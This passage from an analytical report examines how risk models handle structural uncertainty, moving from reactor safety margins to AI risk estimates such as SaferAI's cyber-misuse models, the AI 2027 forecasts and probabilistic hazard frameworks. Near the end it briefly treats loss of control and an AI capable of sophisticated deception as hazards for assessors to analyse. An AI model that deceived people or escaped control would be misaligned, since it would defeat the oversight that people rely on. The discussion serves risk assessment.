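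The same method works for other records. In the PREMIUM benchmark, the bands should have enclosed about 94.5% of the PERICLES measurements but enclosed only 65%, which corresponds to a u of roughly 1.6.

| Record | u | Half-width of a 95% interval, in stated standard deviations | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated uncertainty is right | 0 | 1.96 | 1 |
| Physical measurements | About 1 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
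| PREMIUM bands for PERICLES | About 1.6 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Population and energy projections | About 3 | 8.1 | 4.1 |

In the earlier example, calculated temperatures had a mean of 990 °C and a standard deviation of 60 °C, while the real 95th percentile was 1,209 °C. If the 60 °C is treated as a stated uncertainty and widened with u = 1, the one-sided 95% limit rises to about 1,170 °C, which is still below the real 95th percentile. With u = 1.6 the limit is about 1,230 °C, which is above the real percentile but also above the regulatory maximum of 1,204 °C. With u = 3 it is about 1,360 °C. Whether the reactor gets a licence therefore depends on which historical record is used to set u. PREMIUM, the most relevant of the three, is a single benchmark on one stage of one type of accident.

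Other work also suggests a factor of around 2 for measurements. *Not Normal* (2016), a later and broader analysis of published results, finds that errors typically follow Student's t distribution with 2 to 4 degrees of freedom, and that up to 10% of results disagree by more than 5 standard deviations, even in careful modern research. If the stated scale is right, such a distribution needs a 95% interval 1.4 to 2.2 times the usual width. The paper also notes that past agreement gives only a lower bound on large errors, because several measurements can agree and all be wrong.

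Hatfield (2022), in *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics*, uses disagreement between independent measurements instead of a historical record. Suppose two instruments give −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The usual formula combines them into 0 with a standard deviation of 0.35, although each reading is two of its own standard deviations from 0. Hatfield compares two ways to avoid this false precision. One gives each measurement some probability of being completely wrong, and the other allows for an unknown shift and a wider uncertainty in every measurement. In three case studies, the central uncertainty roughly doubled, while the probabilities of extreme values rose by many orders of magnitude. The two methods' estimates of those probabilities typically differed by about a factor of ten.

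For reactors, the difficulty is finding independent measurements. Hatfield points out that two telescopes observing the same thing cannot reveal a mistake in the physics that both rely on. Similarly, comparing two accident codes that use the same heat-transfer formulas, fitted to the same experiments, cannot reveal a mistake in those formulas.

Shlyakhter's factors also leave out many of the worst errors, because the analysis dropped any value that was off by more than 10 stated standard deviations. A companion paper, *Statistics of Past Errors as a Source of Safety Factors*, excluded 31 of 164 countries from the population data because of extreme errors, some of them due to unexpected migration, and described such cases as the use of a wrong model. An inflation factor derived from the remaining data describes ordinary overconfidence and probably understates the errors at issue here, which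 come from wrong or missing equations.

A multiplier also gives the smallest allowance to the analyst who claims the smallest uncertainty, a weakness shared by NASA's allowance for unknown risks. If the standard deviation in the example had been 10 °C, the widened limit with u = 1 would be only about 30 °C above the mean, although the missing process would still add 120 °C. A fixed margin, such as 0.05 in k, does not shrink when the analyst becomes more confident. Shlyakhter recommends applying the factor only after the ordinary uncertainty analysis and stating it separately, so that others can remove it.

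### The dispute over retained conservatism

Critics have a good case that many margins are arbitrary. The NRC acknowledges that it had approved significantly different fixed margins for different fuel facilities, partly because it had given almost no guidance on how to choose them. Another allowance, for validations with too few experiments, can lower the limit by up to a further 0.05, and the 2025 report found no documented basis for the allowance's values. An example in the same report multiplies the uncertainty in the boron data by five, a factor the NRC text calls "purely arbitrary" but easy to defend.

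However, leaving out a margin means setting it to zero, and the record of past errors shows that zero is too small. The floor of 0.02 shows that a margin can have an empirical basis even though nobody knows which error it will cover. A regulator could base a margin for reactor codes on a record of how far each discovered error moved the calculated temperature.

The objection that pessimistic assumptions hide the real level of safety is also well founded. Yu and colleagues found that when high-pressure injection fails and two low-pressure trains work, about 17% of the probability-weighted cases exceed their 600 °C limit. But that state has a probability of only 0.12%, so the chance of exceeding the limit across all the states they considered was about 0.02%. An analyst who simply assumed the loss of high-pressure injection would report that the reactor often exceeds the limit, and a reader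 could not tell from that result how rare this is.

The 0.02% accounts only for the errors that were sampled, so it is not the real level of safety either. It is more useful for comparing listed accidents than for deciding how much margin to give up.

Margins also cost money. With a lower limit on k, a factory must store less fuel in the same space or process it more slowly, and the NRC reports considerable interest in smaller margins for this reason. In a power reactor, a lower permitted temperature can restrict the power of the hottest fuel. These costs are certain and recur every year, but the margin helps only if the calculation contains a serious error.

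The most technical objection is that an assumption meant to be pessimistic can make the result look better. In a nonlinear code, the worst value of an input may be in the middle of its range, or at the end that seems safer. Yu and colleagues studied breaks of 3 to 8 inches and found the highest temperatures at the smallest, so an analyst who assumed the largest would have chosen the mildest case. They estimated that the worst multiplier on break flow was about 0.91, well inside its range of 0.75 to 1.25. These estimates come from a statistical model trained on only 59 runs, so the values are rough. Emergency-water strainers have the same problem, since a thin layer of debris can block them more than a thick one.

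This objection applies to pessimistic inputs but not to a margin on the result. Lowering the permitted k by 0.05, or the permitted temperature by 100 °C, always makes the test stricter. The charge of hiding the real level of safety is also weaker for such a margin, because a reader can see the number and remove it. The critics' arguments therefore support moving protection from the inputs to a stated margin on the result more than they support removing the protection.

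Defenders of margins argue that every other remedy requires some knowledge of the error. A discrepancy term or a bias correction needs measurements in which the error appears, and a search for missing phenomena succeeds only if somebody recognises them. A margin covers any error that is small enough, whatever its cause, as Duke's margin covered the loss of fuel conductivity.

This defence works only if the error is small enough, so choosing a margin requires a guess about the error's size, even though it doesn't require knowing the cause. In the hypothetical example, the reported limit was 104 °C below the regulatory one, but the missing process added 120 °C. The analysis would have passed with a required margin of 100 °C and failed with one of 150 °C, and nobody could have known beforehand which margin was right.

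Regulators are now considering changes that could reduce these margins. The NRC's July 2026 proposal would let licensees change some calculation methods without prior review. A licensee could then replace a pessimistic model with a realistic one before the NRC had asked what other errors the pessimism was compensating for. In August 2026 the agency also sought comments on its *Draft Interim Staff Guidance* (2026), which covers how staff review risk assessments that support regulatory decisions. The draft does not propose removing a particular margin, but wider use of risk information would help proposals like that of Yu and colleagues, who want to replace fixed assumptions about safety equipment with probabilities.

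In criticality safety, the 2025 report keeps the fixed margin and the general refusal to credit a positive bias. The 2006 guidance, which the NRC later incorporated into its review plan for fuel facilities, warns that better computers lead analysts to make their models more realistic, which removes hidden conservatism, while licensees also ask for smaller fixed margins. This warning applies to reactors too. A facility with a fixed margin of 0.05 and another 0.03 hidden in its models has a total margin of 0.08. If it makes the models fully realistic and later gets approval for a fixed margin of 0.02, it has lost three quarters of its protection. A reviewer can catch this by asking for the total margin before and after every change, including model changes that don't affect the fixed margin.

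## Finding the structural assumptions in AI risk models

A reactor code solves undisputed balance equations, and test facilities can show where its other formulas fail. AI risk modellers, by contrast, choose their own equations and have few recorded harms to test them against. A reviewer therefore has to find the assumptions that have no probability distribution and work out how much the result depends on them. This section does so for a set of models of AI-assisted cyberattacks and for a forecast of when AI will take over programming.

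### Nine cyber-risk models

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate how much AI adds to the damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, led the project. The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and all nine use the same formula:

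expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose that 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, that 2% of attempts succeed, and that each success causes $500,000 in damage. The annual damage is $20 million. If AI raises these values to 120 groups, 25 attempts, 3% and $600,000, the annual damage rises to $54 million, which is 2.7 times as much, although no factor rose by more than half.

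The probability of success is itself a product. The modellers divide an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics. A tactic counts as a step if failing at it would stop the attack. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The modellers set a baseline for every factor, using incident data and expert review. The baseline describes attackers who get no useful help from AI.
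2. They match each factor to one of two benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench, which test AI systems on security tasks. They rank the tasks by difficulty, and the hardest task that an AI can solve stands for its capability.
3. For each factor and capability level, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them.
4. A computer fits a distribution to each answer. Probabilities get a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. Quantities get a PERT distribution, which has a lower limit a, a most likely value m, an upper limit b and a mean of (a + 4m + b)/6.
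5. The computer picks an expert at random, draws one value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies them. Many repetitions produce a distribution of annual damage.

This is parametric propagation, with the factors as inputs and their product as the model. The spread of the output reflects both each expert's uncertainty about the factors' values and the disagreement between experts.

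### Human and simulated experts

Filling in one model takes a lot of work. For ransomware attacks on small companies, each expert had to estimate ten factors at five capability levels. The modellers invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part, giving estimates before a group discussion and again after it. For the other eight scenarios, the modellers simulated experts by giving the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five descriptions of specialists to imitate. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

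With the best AI of October 2025, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Phishing by amateurs had the largest relative increase. Estimates were significantly higher still for an AI that could solve every benchmark task. No single factor accounted for the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one. Murray and colleagues present the results as illustrations and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

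Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The formula multiplies three quantities, so halving each one cuts the total to an eighth. In some cases, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated one.

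The simulated experts also agreed more with one another than the human experts did, and they were less uncertain, especially about more capable AI. The human distributions developed longer tails as capability rose, which makes sense because nobody has yet observed such systems in use, but the simulated distributions did not. All five simulated experts were the same language model, so they probably share blind spots. Eight of the nine published spreads come from these simulated experts and probably understate how much real specialists would disagree.

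In two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell below the baseline when attackers had AI. A real decrease is unlikely, because a capable attacker can stop using a tool that doesn't help. The reason the simulated experts gave was that current tools might mislead attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues identify a second cause, the shape of the distributions. Suppose the baseline for some quantity has a most likely value of 10 and limits of 1 and 100, which gives a mean of 23.5. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value by 20%, to 12, but sets the limits at 5 and 25, the mean falls by 45%, to 13.

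### Assumptions outside the spread

Every expert, human or simulated, worked within the same model structure, so the spread in their answers doesn't reflect any disagreement about that structure. Murray and colleagues discuss the structure's limits at length. The last column of the table gives the likely direction of each error.

| Assumption | What it leaves out | Likely effect on the estimate |
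|---|---|---|
| Each step either succeeds or fails | Partial success, such as an intrusion that works but gives the attacker away | Either direction |
| The attacker follows one path and must complete every step | Other routes to the same goal | Too low |
| Defenders do not respond | New defences, some of them using AI | Too high |
| Attackers have unrestricted use of the AI | Safeguards that stop some of them | Too high |
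| Damage stays within the fitted limits | Rare and extremely costly attacks | Too low |
| Two benchmarks of technical skill are enough | Other abilities, such as persuading people | Either direction |
| Nine scenarios represent the field | Other attacks, including wholly new ones | Too low for cyber risk as a whole |

The errors push the result in different directions, so we can't say whether it is pessimistic or optimistic overall. Murray and colleagues left out defenders because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. That expectation may be right at first, but it becomes less plausible over longer time horizons.

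Some of these gaps are easy to close. To represent safeguards, for example, the modellers could multiply the result by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. Experts could then put a distribution on that probability, and it would become an ordinary input.

The treatment of damage needs a bigger change. Suppose the fitted limits for one attack are $100,000 and $5 million, with a most likely value of $500,000. The mean is about $1.2 million, and the distribution assigns zero probability to damage above $5 million. If 1 attack in 1,000 caused $1 billion of damage, the mean would be about $2.2 million. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling such extremes separately, because experts find it hard to allow for them when estimating an average. The published distributions also describe uncertainty about the *expected* annual damage, so they don't give the chance that damage in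 a particular year will exceed some amount, which a decision-maker may want to know.

The method does not cover wholly new threats. The modellers favoured scenarios that had often happened before, and they measured the effect of AI as a change from a baseline. An attack that nobody has carried out has a baseline of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any factor. If someone can describe the attack, experts can guess absolute numbers for it. Murray and colleagues concede that threats nobody has thought of would require a different approach.

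Comparing the models' predictions with actual harm could reveal some of these errors, but Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that little data links harm directly to AI. They propose reviewing a model if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures show no rise. Even this test is weak for cybercrime, because victims miss some attacks and often conceal those they detect.

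### Five steps with the same average

How a model links the steps of an attack is another structural assumption, and it can matter a lot. Suppose an attack has five steps and each succeeds half the time. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or about 0.031.

Now suppose that half of the targets are poorly defended and half are well defended. Every step succeeds with probability 0.9 against a poorly defended target and 0.1 against a well-defended one. Each step still succeeds half the time on average, but the probability for the whole attack is

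0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ = 0.295

This is more than nine times as high, and nearly all the successes are against poorly defended targets. Sampling the inputs would not reveal the difference, because if experts put the probability of each step between 0.4 and 0.6, the independent chain gives results between 0.010 and 0.078, far below 0.295.

The SaferAI models use experts' estimates of the probability of each step given success at the previous one, so they do not assume that the steps are independent. In the example, an attacker who has completed one step is probably facing a poorly defended target, so the next step succeeds with probability 0.82. Using 0.82 for all four later steps gives 0.5 × 0.82⁴, or 0.226, which removes most of the error. Some error remains because two successes are stronger evidence of a poorly defended target than one.

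Murray and colleagues treat conditioning on the previous step as equivalent to conditioning on all earlier steps. This holds if the expert imagines an attacker who has already completed every earlier step. An expert who considers only the previous step will give a lower probability, and one who ignores the condition and answers 0.5 for each step will again produce an overall probability of 0.031. A reviewer should therefore check the exact wording of the question the experts answered.

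How the computer combines the experts' estimates matters for the same reason. Suppose half the experts say 0.9 for each of five steps and half say 0.1. Drawing all five values from one expert at a time, as the SaferAI models do, gives an average product of 0.295. Drawing each value from a different random expert would give 0.031.

The error also affects comparisons of risk with and without AI. Suppose AI makes 75% of the targets behave like poorly defended ones, which raises the average chance of success per step from 0.5 to 0.7. In the independent chain, the probability of overall success rises from 0.031 to 0.168, a factor of 5.4. With the shared factor, it rises from 0.295 to 0.443, a factor of 1.5. The independent chain understates the risk and exaggerates its relative increase. Murray and colleagues believe their results can be useful for relative comparisons, but those also depend on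 how the model links the steps.

### The growth curve in AI 2027

Forecasts of AI progress affect risk estimates because they estimate how soon a hazard could arise. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. An accompanying model predicted when a superhuman coder would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any programming task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

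The simpler of the model's two methods extrapolated the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. An AI with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. The modellers put distributions on several inputs and ran the model many times. They gave 45% of the weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

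In June 2025 the pseudonymous physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, turned that rule into a formula. If H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ the first doubling time and α the reduction at each doubling, the horizon after time t is

H(t) = H₀ (1 − αt/T₀)^k, with k = ln 2 / ln(1 − α)

For α = 0.1, k is about −6.6. When t reaches T₀/α, the bracket shrinks to zero and the horizon becomes infinite. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months, this happens after 45 months. That date doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so an AI that started at one nanosecond would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that started at 15 minutes.

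The date depends heavily on α. With a reduction of 5% per doubling, the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months, and with 15% after 30 months. But the original model used 10% in every superexponential run, so its spread left out uncertainty about one of its most influential numbers. A revision released shortly before the critique gave α a distribution.

The data were not enough to show which curve was right. METR's record had 11 points, and titotal fitted two different three-parameter curves to it almost equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of a few months. Six possible curves, each with some argument for it but none endorsed by titotal, put the arrival of the superhuman coder anywhere from mid-2026 to 2035, or never.

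Another problem was that the model, when run backwards, implied that AI research was going 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools sped up progress on algorithms by only 3 to 30%. Backcasting like this is a useful check for any forecasting model because it compares the model's structure with something already known.

The second method included a curve fitted to scores on a benchmark of AI research tasks. The modellers varied the curve's assumed maximum score from 1.75 to 2.25 and reported that it hardly affected the result. The target score was 1.5, so the AI could reach it in every case they tried, but it never would with a maximum of 1.4. titotal also found that the simulation did not use the fitted curve, because the forecasters had entered their own dates. A reviewer should therefore read the code as well as the description, and check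 whether a sensitivity test includes values that could change the answer.

### The reply and the next model

The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding errors. Its December 2025 *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* attributes the poor backcast largely to a bug, and fixing that bug moved the median forecast nine months later. Fixing everything that titotal and another critic pointed out, along with some smaller problems, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

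The modellers defended the superexponential curve and said they should have given it more weight. Their main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible with a finite amount of computing power, growth must become faster than exponential at some point.

This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it does not show when the bend starts or that α is 10%. Estimates by the forecaster Eli Lifland implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last between tasks of hours and tasks of weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks and years. The AI Futures Project also accepts that the horizon might stay finite, if even a very capable AI succeeds less often on extremely long tasks.

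Their answer to the nanosecond objection is more convincing. They tie the doubling time to the AI's ability, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the doubling time is 4.5 months at 15 minutes, then the first doubling must take about 16 years, and the horizon becomes infinite about 163 years from the start. But the actual forecast started from 15 minutes, and there the choice of α still matters just as much.

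At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its model. With median inputs, the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides this delay of about five years among four changes.

| Change | Approximate delay | Type |
|---|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly of how the time horizon grows | 1 year | Input values |
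| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year | Input values |
| Less acceleration from AI that helps with research | 2 years | Mostly structure |
| Computing power for experiments as a limit on research | 1 year | Structure |

About three of the five years thus came from changes to how the model works. The old model had assumed that research does not get harder as the easier ideas run out. The group writes, "We didn't realize this implicit assumption". No distribution on the old inputs could have accounted for research getting harder.

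The new model still depends heavily on its growth curve. One of its 33 parameters controls whether successive doublings get easier, and changing that parameter alone can move the date for full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The paper's own model has 8 parameters and does not use time horizons. Its result is similar to the larger model's, but the agreement is only partly independent because METR's Thomas Kwa built the simpler model from the AI Futures Model and took the parameter ranges from other forecasting models and from asking around.

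With Lifland's inputs, the new model's median for full automation of coding was late 2030. Lifland then moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. This adjustment resembles a safety margin on a reactor temperature, except that a reactor analyst knows higher temperatures are the dangerous ones. In a forecast, neither an earlier nor a later date is clearly the safe choice, because people who prepare for 2032 may be unready if the AI arrives in 2027.

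### The forecasts in late 2026

The forecasts moved earlier again during 2026. The table covers three milestones. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over all its human programmers. A superhuman AI researcher, which is harder to achieve, could replace all of the company's human researchers.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
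| April 2025 | Original model, Lifland's inputs | Superhuman coder | August 2027 |
| December 2025 | New model, Lifland's median inputs | Superhuman coder | December 2031 |
| December 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

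The April change comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in the time-horizon method. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, and people still disagree strongly about the shape of the curve. The August update added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

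A simpler calculation uses coding uplift. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, with the excess over 1 doubling every 5 months, and expected an automated coder at an uplift of 20. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028. If the excess doubled every 3.5 months, as surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest, the date would be around November 2027.

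All three methods gave similar dates. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and the AI Futures Project admits that these people may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Agreement between the methods is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasters would be.

The November change came after METR estimated that Anthropic was making research progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development.

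Other measures lagged the scenario, but by less than many critics expected. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised this to about 75% in July. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI had progressed faster over 18 months than superforecasters, the general public or AI experts had forecast.

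These results are consistent with titotal's critique, which showed that the evidence for the curve was weak and the stated uncertainty too small. The critique did not show that AI would arrive late. If the November forecast proves right, the original model will have come closer to the date than its corrected successors, possibly because its errors cancelled, as two errors in a reactor code can. A more direct test of the curve is whether each doubling of the time horizon takes about a tenth less time than the one before. That test may soon become impossible. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have almost stopped measuring time horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost far more to build and to time with human workers.

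## Using an AI risk estimate when its structure is uncertain

Anyone can check a forecast of AI progress once the date arrives. An estimate of catastrophic risk is harder to check, because its purpose is to help prevent the outcome that would test it. This rules out discrepancy terms and bias factors, two of the remedies that reactor analysts use. Both come from comparing predictions with observed outcomes, and the AI catastrophes that modellers worry about have not happened.

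The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence of safety. If the probability of a catastrophe were 45% per year, five years would still pass without one about 5% of the time. At 95% confidence, five years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only annual probabilities above 45%. This calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, but AI systems change every few months.

Analysts can still search for omissions and keep a margin, since neither requires an observed catastrophe. But without observed outcomes, it is hard to know when they have searched enough or how large the margin should be.

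### Checking parts of a model

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The workshop focused on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. The participants considered validation one of the least developed parts of the field. They did not agree on a standard for it, but they identified several partial checks.

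One option is to validate a single component of the risk model. Developers already run uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system improves people's performance at a harmful task, such as a hacking challenge for novices. Suppose a risk model assumes that AI raises a novice's chance of completing one step of an attack from 10% to 30%. In a trial with 100 people in each group, 10 succeed without AI and 18 succeed with it. The difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to +18, so the assumed rise of 20 points is probably too large. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing such results with the model's estimates before adding them to the model, much as a reactor analyst reserves data from one test facility to check a model's predictions.

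The trial tests one factor under trial conditions. It doesn't show how the factors combine, and volunteers may behave differently from criminals who have months to prepare.

Back-testing runs the model on past years and compares the results with recorded incidents. It can expose large errors about common harms, such as predicting ten times as much fraud as anyone has reported. It cannot detect small errors, because sources disagree widely about how much damage attacks cause. AI's contribution is also difficult to isolate. Public databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did. As more attackers use AI, fewer attacks without it will be available as a baseline.

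In a sensitivity check, an analyst varies an input and records how far the result moves. If the result barely moves, an error in that input matters less. The workshop also discussed Shapley values, which divide a result among the inputs by averaging each input's contribution over every order in which an analyst could add them. If different groups of experts supply different numbers but the same inputs come out as most important, the model is at least internally consistent. However, that consistency doesn't test the model against reality. An analyst can't vary a process that the model leaves out, so an incomplete model can easily pass these checks.

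Adding more detail to a model quickly makes it harder to estimate. A model with 5 inputs has 10 pairs that might be correlated, and one with 10 inputs has 45. Most current models assume that inputs are independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Estimating all the correlations from sparse data could add more uncertainty than it removes. Many participants doubted that the available data justify more complex models.

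Analysts can more easily record every assumption, the evidence for it and their confidence in it. The modellers can then revise the estimate when an assumption fails, for example after a developer releases a much more capable AI or someone discovers a new kind of attack. The participants preferred revising estimates after such events to relying on a fixed schedule.

### Averaging rival models

When nobody knows which structure is right, analysts can build several models and compare them. This collection is called an ensemble. Bayesian model averaging combines its members into one prediction:

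P(Y | data) = w₁ P(Y | M₁, data) + … + w_K P(Y | M_K, data)

Y is the outcome, M₁ to M_K are the models, and the weights w₁ to w_K sum to 1. Each model's weight is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the observed data under that model.

The five-step cyberattack from the previous section had a 0.031 chance of success if its steps were independent and a 0.295 chance if there were two kinds of target, poorly and well defended. Suppose an analyst gives the two structures equal weight and then learns that 3 of 20 attacks succeeded.

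| Structure | Chance of success | Weight before | Probability of 3 successes in 20 | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 0.031 | 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.21 |
| Two kinds of target | 0.295 | 0.50 | 0.077 | 0.79 |

The averaged chance of success is 0.21 × 0.031 + 0.79 × 0.295, or about 0.24. Propagating input uncertainty through either model alone would have left out the difference between their estimates.

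Jackson and colleagues make a good case for ensembles, since agreement between models with different assumptions is some reason for confidence and disagreement shows which assumptions matter. In weather forecasting, Bayesian averaging has produced well-calibrated probabilities and narrower prediction intervals than unweighted ensembles. Models that disagree about the size of a risk can still agree on what to do about it, as the same attack shows.

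| Measure | Chance of success, independent steps | Chance of success, two kinds of target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | 0.295 |
| Halve the attacker's chance at one step | 0.016 | 0.148 |
| Properly defend 60% of the weak targets | 0.001 | 0.118 |
| Properly defend 40% of the weak targets | 0.005 | 0.177 |

Defending 60% of the weak targets is better under both structures than halving the chance at one step, so a decision-maker can choose that defense without knowing which structure is right. Defending 40% is better only if the steps are independent. An analyst should therefore check, for each decision, whether the same option is better under both structures.

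When combining models of catastrophic risk, the hardest part to justify is the weight given to each model. Weather forecasters can check their models against new outcomes every day, but modellers of AI catastrophes have no outcomes to use, so they must choose the weights by judgment. Data on common attacks can provide weights, but they favour the model that best predicts common attacks, which may predict rare ones poorly.

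A more basic limit is that the weights add up to 1 over the models that somebody has built, so a missing model gets no weight. Suppose neither structure includes a new route into the targets that AI has opened, and the real chance of success is 0.5. No weighted average of 0.031 and 0.295 can reach 0.5. If 10 of 20 attacks succeed, the second structure gets almost all the weight, and the analyst becomes nearly certain of a model whose estimate, 0.295, is still too low.

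Climate science has had the same problem. Parker and Risbey, in *False Precision, Surprise and Improved Uncertainty Assessment*, describe a method for combining climate models that gives zero probability to any range of change that none of the models predicts. An analyst could reserve some weight for "none of these models", but would have to guess both the weight and the risk in that case. Ord and colleagues' formula, which allows for an argument being flawed, requires the same two guesses.

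AI risk models may share many omissions because they draw on the same attack catalogues, benchmarks and small group of specialists. Workshop participants discussed building models from standard components, which would make the models easier to compare but would also repeat any error in a component in every model that uses it. If AI is used to simulate the experts, the estimates also depend on the kind of system whose risk is being assessed.

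### Estimates as lower bounds

Every model in an ensemble may also cover too few scenarios. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on the total risk, because they cover only part of what could go wrong. There is no objective test for whether a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has well-developed catalogues of attacks, and loss of control has no past cases to start from.

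Tests of what an AI can do have a similar limit. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that benchmarks, evaluations and attempts to provoke harmful behaviour establish only lower bounds on an AI's capabilities. If testers fail to get an AI to do something, it may be incapable of it, or they may not have found the right approach. A risk model that uses such a result as an input can therefore underestimate the risk even from scenarios it includes.

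An estimate that leaves out some scenarios can safely be called a lower bound only if it does not overestimate the ones it includes. The SaferAI cyber models assume that defenders do not respond and that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI. Both assumptions raise the estimates, so the total could be too high even with scenarios missing. A reviewer should check for such assumptions before treating a result as a lower bound.

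### A wider search for hazards

A better search can reduce the missing part. Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, adapted probabilistic risk assessment for this purpose. Their framework starts from the AI system instead of a list of familiar threats, and divides the subject into four categories:

- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as expertise in cybersecurity or biology
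- affordances, which are the inputs, tools and surroundings that let the system act, such as access to a particular piece of software
- impact domains, where harm to individuals, society or the biosphere would occur

Three further levels narrow each category to clusters of hazards, and a fifth lists individual hazards. The upper levels are meant to be comprehensive, but the fifth contains only examples, which assessors must supplement for the system they are assessing.

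The assessors then work through the categories in several ways. In bottleneck analysis, they imagine one aspect at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and ask what new harm becomes possible. For example, they might ask how much better a system would have to get at combining different kinds of reasoning before it could carry out sophisticated deception. They also consider how an AI could do harm, both by succeeding at a dangerous task and by failing at a useful one. Finally, they look for combinations, such as strong planning with a poor grasp of side effects.

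For each hazard, assessors trace the path from the system to the harm and work backwards from the harm to its possible causes. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as factors of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

This kind of search can include attacks that have never happened, which methods based on past incidents tend to miss, but it gives less detail about each hazard. The framework is designed to give "a mediocre answer to the right question" rather than an excellent answer to the wrong one. That is sensible when omissions are the main concern, but poorly suited to deciding whether a particular risk is just above or just below a limit.

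Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the search is still incomplete. The number of combinations grows quickly, from 780 pairs of 40 aspects to 9,880 groups of three. Even when assessors consider the right category, a panel with a shared blind spot can overlook a hazard, as the panels on reactor fuel did. The framework calls for an "ample buffer" in the assessed risk to account for risks that nobody has identified.

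### A limit, an estimate and a margin

Suppose a regulator allows an AI system at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing more than $1 billion in damage. If the listed scenarios add up to 1 in 500, the system exceeds the limit no matter what the list leaves out, as long as the listed estimates are not too high. The developer then has to reduce the risk or show that an estimate is wrong.

Now suppose the listed scenarios add up to a risk of 4 in 10,000. The system meets the limit of 1 in 1,000 only if the unlisted scenarios add less than 6 in 10,000. The model provides no evidence about those scenarios, so its result does not establish that the system is safe enough. The decision depends on an estimate of how much of the total risk the listed scenarios account for.

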